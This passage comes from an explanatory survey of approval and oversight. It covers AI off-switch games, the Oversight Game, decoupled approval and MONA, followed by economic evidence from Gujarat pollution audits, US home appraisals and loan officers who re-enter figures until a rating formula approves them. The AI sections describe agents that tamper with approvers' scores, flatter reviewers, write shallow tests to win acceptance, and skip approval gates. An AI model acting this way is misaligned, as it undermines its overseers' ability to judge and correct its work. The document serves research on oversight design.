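where *g* is the average rate at which the human's chance of consenting rises with the action's value, and *p* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours asking if the human's answers track the action's value. If the answers have nothing to do with its value, *g* is zero and asking has no advantage.

Later work examines human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) starts from the point that a robot can't always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates, as a machine-learning system would. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

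Developers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated doubts make a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Accurate doubts are also hard to produce, since Uesato and colleagues describe reliable uncertainty estimates as a key difficulty for neural networks.

The result also depends on there being no penalty for asking. A robot that is 99 percent sure gets 9.8 by acting and 9.9 by asking a perfect judge, so any penalty above 0.1 is enough to make it act alone. The result also requires the human's answer to be the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

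### When the human and the AI see different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and the assistant's code is equally likely to be legacy or modern. Only the user knows which system it is, and only the assistant knows which type of code it has. Legacy code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Modern code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

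If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system refuses because the average payoff is −1, while a user with the new system accepts because it is 2. The overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then earns 1 on average, and modern code earns 5 on the new system and nothing on the old one, where the user refuses it. This raises the overall average to 1.75.

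The assistant shares the user's interests completely and the user is rational, yet the best policy skips the approval gate half the time. An agent can therefore bypass an approver even when it has no conflicting interest. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may not capture everything the user cares about, so the user could still object to a policy that maximises them.

Giving the approver more information can backfire by making the assistant ask for approval less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant asks about both types of code. When the user sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type without asking. Letting the assistant send the user a limited message can also make it ask less often.

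If the assistant can pass on everything it sees, however, there is always a best policy in which it asks every time. In the file example, the user would accept legacy code on the old system and modern code on the new one, and refuse the rest, for an average of 2. An AI agent can therefore ask every time without loss if it tells its approver everything it knows, the approver has time to take it in, and the agent has no reason to slant the account.

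### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision by a robot that already has the right aim. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) covers repeated decisions in which both sides learn when oversight is worth the trouble. An existing agent proposes each action, and an added control layer chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change or stop the action only if the layer asks and the human oversees. If the layer plays, the action goes ahead even if the human chose to oversee, so safety depends on whether the layer asks.

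Overman and Bayati give two conditions under which the human can't lose when the AI gains by acting autonomously in a situation where it used to ask. The game must be a *Markov potential game*, in which each party's payoff is the sum of a shared quantity and a private part that the party's own behaviour can't affect. The human's private part also must not fall when the AI stops asking.

For example, suppose the AI gains 3 by no longer asking. Its private part hasn't changed, so the shared quantity must have risen by 3, and the human gains at least 3 as long as the human's private part doesn't fall. But if being asked taught the human something worth 5, the human's private part falls by 5 and the human loses 2 overall. The second requirement rules this out, so it is hard to meet wherever people need to follow an agent's work to supervise it later.

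The simplest way to meet both requirements is to give the AI and the human the same reward, which makes the guarantee true almost by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove a looser version. If the two payoffs never differ by more than 5, for example, the human must gain whenever the AI gains more than 10. A proposer paid by volume fits neither version well, because its payoff can rise while the approver's falls.

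Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version on 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't make clear which guests. They trained two copies of a language model, one as the AI and one in the human's place, and held back 30 tasks for testing. On average over ten training runs, the AI learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky points and 3.9 percent of safe ones, while the model in the human's place oversaw 99.8 percent of risky points and 2.7 percent of safe ones. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward already penalises the right mistakes, but the experiment didn't test how tired or hurried people would respond, or what the AI would learn from a reward for acceptance.

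### Decoupled approval

Another approach changes which action the approver scores, without changing the agent's aims. In ordinary training, the approver scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that interferes with the scoring can raise its own score. Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*, in which the agent chooses two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and the approver scores the other. Training then uses the score only to make the scored action more or less likely.

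Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. Work deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the approver enters next. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action the approver is scoring. That adds 5 on average to both scores, so work gets 6, tampering gets 5, and training favours work.

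This argument assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider that too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own scores in particular. For instance, an agent that convinces its user that bold edits are a sign of skill makes bold edits score better than cautious ones.

If tampering in the example adds 10 only when the approver is scoring tampering, it averages 5, compared with 1 for work. But if the agent starts out tampering only one time in twenty, tampering averages 0.5, which is less than work. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a low initial rate of tampering may protect decoupled approval in some settings where their assumption fails, but they haven't proved it.

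The approver must also accurately score actions that the agent hasn't taken, which can be harder than scoring actions whose results are visible. Decoupling doesn't help against misleading descriptions, and it can't replace an approval gate, where the approver judges the action that is about to happen. A developer could use both, with the gate determining which actions go ahead and the approver's answers to separate questions providing the training scores.

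### MONA

Even if the approver's scores are accurate when training begins, an agent may learn to use an early step to make later approval easier to get. It can learn this because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for each step includes the rewards that come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to prevent this. Under MONA, the signal includes only the reward for that step and an overseer's advance judgement of how useful the step will be, so any foresight in the signal has to come from the overseer.

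Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then proposes code. It earns a reward of 10 if a reviewer accepts the code. The reviewer accepts it half the time when the tests are thorough, because they reveal faults, and 90 percent of the time when the tests are shallow and hide them. The overseer rates thorough tests at 3 and shallow ones at 1.

| First step | Overseer's rating | Average reward from the second step | Signal to the first step, ordinary training | Signal to the first step, MONA |
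|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Shallow tests | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours shallow tests because it credits the first step with the later acceptance, while MONA favours thorough ones. MONA removes the incentive to choose shallow tests even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick. If both kinds of test got a 3, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either, while ordinary training would still favour shallow tests by 12 to 8.

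This protection depends on the overseer rating the tests without waiting to see their outcome. An overseer who gave high ratings to whichever tests led to acceptance would again be rewarding the first step for the result of the second. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that basing approval on outcomes can bring back the behaviour MONA is meant to prevent.

MONA doesn't remove the incentive for flattery that takes only one step. Suppose that in the second step, after writing thorough tests, the agent can raise the chance of acceptance from 50 to 60 percent by praising the reviewer's judgement. The praise increases the average reward for that step from 5 to 6 under either method. Using causal influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but still has an incentive to control its current reward and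 the overseer's current approval.

MONA's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as a step. If a step is an entire conversation, an agent can win someone's trust in the first half and use it in the second, and MONA won't prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

MONA can also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably judge.

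### Incentives in training and goals in the model

These analyses concern what a training procedure favours, which may differ from what the trained model is trying to do. A model that learned to flatter reviewers without any goal involving them might flatter out of habit even where it gains nothing. If the model's goal were to get approval, it could switch to another method when flattery stopped working.

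A model may also fail to learn behaviour that its training would reward, because training can strengthen only what the model tries and some algorithms don't find the policy with the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning agents averaged −2.6 on a task where 2.7 was possible. Changing the algorithm can also change what a model learns under the same reward. Uesato and colleagues kept the approver's scoring rule the same, but one of their algorithms learned to tamper when they left out a correction for how often it tried each action.

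A model can also acquire a goal that it was never rewarded for pursuing. Ward and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing the intended task, from misgeneralisation, where it learns the wrong lesson from feedback that may have been correct. Suppose an agent trains on tasks where the approver always says yes. It has no incentive to influence the approver during training, but it may learn to finish tasks no matter what and later treat a refusal as an obstacle.

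Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes a training incentive but can't guarantee that the model won't plan over several steps for other reasons. If developers give a model a lasting character, that character may lead it to do things its reward didn't encourage. Developers who change the reward to stop a model flattering its approvers still have to test the new version, because the flattery may continue.

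## Changing who chooses and pays the approver: pollution audits and home appraisals

In the economic models, an approver who could lose business by refusing will sometimes pass bad proposals. Researchers can test this by taking away the proposer's power to choose and pay the approver, then checking whether the approver's reports change. Economists ran such a test with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The United States made a similar but weaker change to home appraisals in 2009.

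Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original scheme, most plants hired and paid a private firm, which measured emissions in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors didn't license the plants, but a report of emissions below the legal limit was in effect an approval, since the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

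The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

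### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

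1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

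After the first two changes, auditors risked far less business by reporting a violation, because the plant could no longer dismiss them or withhold their fee. Backchecks made false reports more likely to be discovered, and accuracy pay meant that auditors lost more money if they were caught.

Late in the second year, the colleges also measured emissions at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the backchecks found 59 percent over it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the backchecks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

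The backchecks did not show the same cluster of readings just below the limit. They would have if the cluster had an innocent explanation, either that plants cleaned up only as much as the law demanded or that officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met.

The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have no reason to hide good results. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Some of the false reporting was therefore cost-cutting, although auditors could skip the measurements only because their clients wanted a pass, accurate or not.

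The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. But auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings at these plants in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

### The same auditors under both sets of rules

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the type of auditor each system attracted doesn't explain the result. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, compared with 15 points across all firms.

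The comparison also makes it unlikely that extra income, or knowing that researchers were watching, explains the result, since either should have affected a firm's work at all its plants. The version of the test that subtracted the backcheck from each audit reading is less conclusive. It had far fewer observations, and its estimate within firms was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone else pays the fee. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Without backchecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

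The experiment offers some separate evidence for accuracy pay. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the other plants, after allowing for earlier trends. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so anything else that changed at those plants that year could have contributed. The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes an institution should choose if it can afford only one.

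### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

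The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. In the regulator's records, plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure notice or lost their electricity in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants at over ten times the limit.

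This result is less certain than the one on auditors. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were real because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they count only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

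### Adoption in Gujarat and across India

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the experiment. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed price. Statewide adoption left no comparable group under the old rules, so it can't serve as a second test. The evidence still comes mainly from the original two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

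India's national government has since adopted part of the idea. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors to projects. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules ban other financial ties between auditors and plants but don't address the conflict of interest created by the audit fee itself. In June 2026, the environment minister was promoting the audits as a way to curb illegal mining (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026). If plants can choose and pay their own auditors under the new scheme, they will have the same power over those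 auditors that Gujarat's plants once had over theirs.

### Home appraisals before 2009

An American mortgage lender needs to know what a home is worth in case the borrower stops paying. An appraiser estimates the value, and the lender usually bases the loan on the appraisal or the purchase price, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 and the lender will advance 80 percent, or $320,000. If the appraisal is only $380,000, the loan falls to $304,000, and the buyer must find another $16,000, renegotiate the price or give up the purchase. An appraisal above $400,000 would not increase the loan.

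Anyone who gets paid only if the sale goes through therefore wants an appraisal at or above the price. Before 2009, a loan officer or mortgage broker typically sent the sales contract, which stated the price, to an appraiser from a list of favourites. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* examines home purchase loans that New Century, a large lender to risky borrowers, made between 2003 and 2006. It found that 47 percent of the appraisals exactly matched the purchase price and only 2 percent fell below it. The 2 percent figure understates how often appraisals came in low, because many sales with low appraisals collapsed before the lender made a loan.

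Appraisals matched the price exactly more often where appraisers faced more competition. Where the number of appraisers per sale was one standard deviation higher, the share of exact matches was 3.7 percentage points higher. One would expect this if loan officers took their business elsewhere after a low appraisal.

The economist Konstantinos Tzioumis, by contrast, found that only a minority of appraisers systematically inflated values, and that those who did got no more work afterwards. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* objects that Tzioumis measured how far appraisals exceeded the price, whereas a loan officer cares only whether they reach it. The objection is reasonable. Cases in which an appraiser lost work because of a low appraisal would settle the matter, but they are largely missing from data on completed loans.

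### The Home Valuation Code of Conduct

In November 2007, New York's attorney general sued over appraisals for Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender. *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) describes how the lender had threatened to end its contract with eAppraiseIT, a company that arranged appraisals, and how eAppraiseIT responded by drawing up a list of appraisers the lender found acceptable. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had bought many of Washington Mutual's loans. The case pushed them into an agreement with the attorney general, and the resulting Code took effect on May 1, 2009.

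The Code barred the staff who produced loans from choosing appraisers and limited contact between the two. The lender could still have another department choose and pay the appraiser, or authorise an outside company to do so, and many lenders turned to appraisal management companies. Congress replaced the Code in 2010 with a law that kept several of its provisions.

Ding and Nakamura, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimated the Code's effect with *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't. The Code applied to loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, which in most of the country meant loans of up to $417,000. The appraisal data gave home prices but not loan amounts, so the economists used a home price of $521,250 as the cutoff, because a buyer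 who pays 20 percent of that price in cash borrows exactly $417,000.

The table compares the six months up to March 2009 with the six months from June 2009, before any statistical adjustments.

| Share of appraisals | Homes below the line, before | Homes below the line, after | Homes above the line, before | Homes above the line, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the contract price | 11.0% | 15.2% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
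| More than 5 percent above the contract price | 13.6% | 9.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The share of appraisals that were low rose by 4.2 percentage points among the cheaper homes and 2.7 points among the more expensive ones, so the Code accounts for about 1.5 points on this simple comparison. After adjusting for the lender, the city and local conditions such as foreclosures, Ding and Nakamura estimated the effect at 2.1 points. The effect was 4.7 points in the four states hit hardest by the housing crash.

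They also estimate that the Code reduced the share of very high appraisals by 1.2 percentage points, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Most of the fall in very high appraisals happened on both sides of the line, which suggests that the falling market contributed more to it than the Code did. Valuations remained inflated on average. In an earlier analysis of refinancing, where a borrower replaces an existing mortgage, Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao credited the Code with reducing the bias by as much as 45 percent.

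Lenders were turning down fewer applicants by late 2009, but refusals fell more slowly for loans under the Code than for other loans. Relative to other loans, the chance of refusal rose by 1.2 percentage points for refusals because the home wasn't worth enough, and by 3.3 points for refusals for any reason.

These refusals could mean that honest appraisers were stopping bad loans, or that nervous ones were stopping good loans. Ding and Nakamura couldn't tell which, because they had no independent measure of what each home was worth. There is reason to suspect both. Management companies often paid appraisers less and sometimes sent them to areas they didn't know well, and appraisals ordered through these companies came in low more often than those lenders ordered directly. Appraisers also had less to lose by being too cautious once loan staff could no longer punish a low appraisal. In Gujarat,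 by contrast, the backchecks would have exposed auditors who overstated pollution as well as those who understated it.

### Shading after the reform

Appraisers value a home largely by comparing it with similar homes that sold recently and adjusting for the differences. If an appraiser records one of those homes as smaller or in worse condition than it was, the home being appraised looks more valuable by comparison. Since 2011, appraisers have had to report these details in a standard form. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu used the records for 2013 to 2017 to look for this kind of misreporting in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*.

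They first examined about 367,000 homes that an appraiser had valued and later used as a comparison for another home. In almost half of these cases, the appraiser's two descriptions differed. On average, appraisers described a home as larger and in better condition when valuing it than when using it as a comparison.

A stricter test compared how the same appraiser described the same comparison home in different reports. The past sale was the same each time, so renovations or better access to the home couldn't explain a change in its description. When the new home's contract price was higher than a computer estimate of its value, which made an honest appraisal more likely to fall short, appraisers described the comparison home as slightly worse. On average, they reported it as four square feet smaller, a difference worth roughly $900 on the paper's figures, and rated its condition, design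 and view slightly lower. These averages cover millions of reports, most of which didn't change the description, so the slant in individual cases could be much larger.

Among buyers who borrowed a large share of the price, those whose appraisals contained an understated comparison were 6 to 15 percent more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments. Eriksen and colleagues compared loans from the same lenders and from the same state and quarter, but the loans with shaded appraisals may have been riskier in other ways. They also couldn't measure how much shading the Code prevented, because the detailed records began after it.

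*Competition and Appraisal Inflation* suggests that bias persists partly because appraisers still compete for work from lenders and management companies. Another reason is that they still know the price everyone hopes they will reach. Eriksen and other colleagues studied foreclosed homes that two appraisers had valued between 2012 and 2015, only one of whom knew the contract price. The appraiser who knew it chose different comparison sales, made different adjustments, and arrived at that price. Such an appraiser may be responding to pressure, or may unconsciously favour evidence for a number already in mind. Changing who hires the appraiser would help with the pressure, but only hiding the price would deal with the unconscious bias.

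### How far the two studies can be trusted

The Gujarat experiment provides much stronger evidence of causation because a random draw decided which plants came under the new rules. The Philadelphia study depends on the assumption that, without the Code, appraisals of cheaper and more expensive homes would have changed in the same way. That is a strong assumption during a housing crash, and Ding and Nakamura acknowledge that the crash hit some parts of the market harder than others. They left out the cheapest homes to make the groups more similar.

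Their comparison group was also partly under the Code. Only about 24 percent of buyers above the price line took out loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The rest put down more cash and borrowed less, so the Code could apply to them, which should make the estimated effect too small. When Ding and Nakamura moved the comparison group to higher prices, where more buyers had large loans, the estimated rise in low appraisals grew from 2.1 to as much as 3.3 points, as expected if the Code was the cause.

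The American evidence is stronger in one respect, because it comes from a rule that applied across a national market and reflects how lenders adjusted to it, including their shift to management companies. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years and covered mostly textile plants in two regions. Duflo and colleagues caution that other kinds of audit may need different arrangements. For example, a financial auditor who must first learn a client's books might need an assignment of several years.

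The studies measured different things, and Gujarat's auditors started from a much worse position, so the gap between an 80 percent fall in false reports and a change of one or two percentage points in appraisals doesn't show that random assignment works better than separating departments. But the reforms also left different amounts of power with the party that wanted a yes. A Gujarat plant could no longer choose its auditor or set the fee, while an American lender could still do both through another department.

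## Bank lending records: loan officers and the officers who approve their loans

Gujarat's plants and America's mortgage lenders paid outsiders for the reports they needed. The officer who proposes a loan and the officer who approves it usually work for the same bank, which sets their pay. Researchers can also see which approvals were mistakes, because within a year or two the borrower has either kept up the payments or fallen behind. They can therefore study both how pay changes loan officers' decisions and whether a second person's approval prevents bad loans.

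### Paying loan officers by volume

In 2005, one of the largest American commercial banks switched about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to volume pay. They now received 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus that depended mainly on the amount they lent, and also on the number of loans and the speed of their decisions. Officers lost the bonus if a later review found more than 5 percent of their approvals unsatisfactory. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) compared these officers with colleagues who stayed on a salary. The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, and it changed the pay of everyone on one of them. The groups were therefore not chosen at random, but in 2004 they had received similar applications and made similar loans.

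Volume pay increased the number of new loans by 31 percent, their average size by 15 percent and their default rate by 24 percent. Agarwal and Ben-David detected no significant increase in the number or quality of applications, although managers had hoped that the officers would find new customers. The officers approved more of the applications they were already getting. In 17 percent of their approvals, they lent more than the applicant had requested, compared with about 3.5 percent among officers on a salary.

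On paper, these loans looked no riskier than before. The officers on volume pay gave almost twice as much weight to outside credit scores and only about a third as much to their own risk ratings, which reflected what they learned from interviewing applicants. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were overlooking bad signs that didn't appear in the credit scores. The larger loans also contributed to the defaults.

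Throughout, each loan needed approval from a committee made up of the branch manager and the loan officer. The manager's career depended on how those decisions turned out, not on the officer's bonus, but defaults still rose. The manager may have heard a rosier account of the applicants or may have deferred to the officer, and the loan records can't show which. In early 2006 the bank's risk-management division, which had been checking the results every month, recommended ending the scheme, and the bank put everyone back on a salary.

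Volume pay has a similar effect on people whose only job is to approve or reject loans. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited loan officers from Indian banks to judge real applications for small-business loans. The applications were at least a year old, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In this part of the Indian market, sales agents find the borrowers and loan officers decide without meeting them, so the participants acted as approvers. The researchers randomly assigned one of three pay schemes for each session, and the 206 officers made 14,369 decisions in total.

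| Pay scheme | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined | Approving pays if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | 50% |
| Penalty for defaults | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | 0% |

The last column follows from the payments. Under the baseline, for instance, an officer earns an average of 10 rupees by approving a loan with an even chance of repayment, the same as by declining it. Under the volume bonus, an officer who cared only about money would approve every loan without reading the file.

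The volume bonus raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, from 71 percent. Cole and colleagues think concern for their reputations and careers kept the officers from approving more loans, and point out that older officers, who had less to gain from impressing anyone, read less of each file. The penalty scheme made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that had defaulted, while barely reducing approvals overall. Paying the officers three months late weakened the good effects of the penalty scheme, but it also seemed to reduce the harm done by the volume bonus.

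The officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness. The researchers told them that these ratings didn't affect their pay and that the staff running the sessions would never review them. Yet under the volume bonus, officers rated the same applicants up to 0.16 standard deviations higher. There was no approver, so they can't have been trying to mislead one. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers may have looked less hard for bad news, worried about how it would look to approve a loan they had rated poorly, or persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were sound. Measured effort was not significantly lower under the bonus, which is some evidence against the first explanation. If the officers had persuaded themselves, a penalty for lying would do little to correct the ratings, because they would believe what they wrote.

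### Re-entering the figures until a formula says yes

A bank can try to avoid this problem by letting a formula decide. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, 2013) studied a major European bank that did so for consumer loans. The loan officer typed in the applicant's income, living costs, assets and debts. The computer combined these with other data, such as an outside credit score, into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a fixed cut-off. The officer couldn't overrule a rejection but could change the figures and try again.

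The data cover 242,011 applications that 5,634 loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The officers' bonus, up to a quarter of their salary, depended on the loans they made and not on whether borrowers repaid. A one-notch better rating also increased the fee for a loan, but the average fee was about 20 times that increase. The officers therefore had far more to gain from getting a rejected application past the cut-off than from improving the rating of one that had already passed.

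One application from 4 May 2009 shows how they could do it. The cut-off at the time was 11. The officer entered debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900 euros, and the computer returned a 12. Raising the income to 1,950 made no difference. Cutting the debts to 10,000 produced an 11, which met the cut-off. The officer then tried 19,000 and got another 12. Less than a minute later the officer put the debts back to 10,000 and booked the loan. The five attempts took 13 minutes.

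The bank's main systems kept only the last attempt. A little-used risk-management system stored every attempt, and most loan officers didn't know about it. Its records show a jump in the number of attempts at the cut-off. The jump moved when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009. The bank made the change because it was worried about the financial crisis, and it didn't lower anyone's sales targets.

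| Rating on the first attempt | Average attempts when the cut-off was 14 | Average attempts when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

An applicant who first scored 12 passed in 2008 but failed in 2009, and officers made extra attempts for these applicants only in 2009. If these applications were harder to enter correctly, they would have needed extra attempts in both years. Applicants who first scored 15 failed in both years, but they were one notch from passing in 2008 and four notches away in 2009, when officers made fewer attempts for them.

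A rejection is a good reason to check the figures, so Berg and colleagues used defaults to test whether officers had been correcting honest mistakes. If the extra attempts had made the figures more accurate, loans with the same final rating should have defaulted about equally often, however many attempts they took. Under the old cut-off, 12.15 percent of loans with a final rating of 14 and more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of those with one or two attempts. At a final rating of 12, well inside the limit, the gap was only about half a percentage point. Loans with more than two attempts also defaulted more often at the new cut-off, where the rates were 10.11 and 7.83 percent.

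The details also suggest manipulation. Default was more common when the attempts followed each other quickly and when the officer had lowered the figures for the applicant's debts or living costs. Officers need a document to add income but not to leave out a debt. The bank checked a random sample of files later, but nobody compared the figures with the documents before the loan went out.

The formula still stopped most of the applications it was meant to stop. About 16 percent of those that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last. Even so, the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the officers' incentives cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. It also finds manipulation throughout the workforce, with low-performing officers doing more of it towards the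 end of the year.

Nobody pressured an approver in this case, because the approver was a rule. Loan officers couldn't threaten or flatter it, so they skewed the information they gave it. The bank had made this easy by answering every attempt immediately, allowing unlimited attempts, and hiding the failed ones from almost everyone who might have asked about them.

### Ratings that a credit officer must approve

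A human approver can notice when an application looks odd. At the six Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied, credit officers reviewed about three-quarters of the 10,568 ratings that 580 loan officers gave to small-business clients between 2006 and 2013. The loan officers could influence a rating in two ways. They answered seven questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management, and a computer combined their answers with the firm's accounts to produce a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). They could then override the computer's rating if they filed a report giving their reasons.

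When no approval was needed, loan officers raised ratings an average of 0.06 notches above what neutral answers and no override would have produced, compared with 0.28 notches when a credit officer had to approve the rating. After adjusting for differences between clients and between loan officers, Brown and colleagues estimated that requiring approval added about 0.2 notches, the one-in-five figure given earlier. The credit officers took off 0.12 notches on average, about half the raw difference of 0.22.

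The credit officers corrected some kinds of inflation more than others. They reversed about one in six overrides, but almost never reversed an improvement that came from the seven questions. An override comes with a written explanation that the credit officer can question, whereas it's much harder for someone who has never met the managing director to dispute that the firm has "above average" management.

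Experienced loan officers relied more on the safer method of inflating ratings. Brown and colleagues split the ratings by whether the loan officer had already completed more than 22 ratings, the median. Both groups inflated ratings by about 0.2 notches when approval was required. The less experienced officers did so mostly through overrides (0.16 notches, against 0.05 through the questions), while the experienced ones did so more through the questions (0.13) than through overrides (0.07). Experienced officers may have learned what credit officers let through, although loan officers showed no immediate reaction when a credit officer corrected them. Another possible explanation is that officers who inflated ratings in less obvious ways stayed in the job longer.

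The estimate of 0.2 notches rests largely on comparisons between banks. Within the one bank that had large numbers of ratings both with and without approval, the estimate falls to 0.09 and is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Without adjusting for differences between loan officers, it rises to 0.16, but the bank's more experienced staff needed approval less often, so that figure may partly reflect experience. The evidence that approval causes inflated ratings is therefore weaker than one would expect from the number of ratings.

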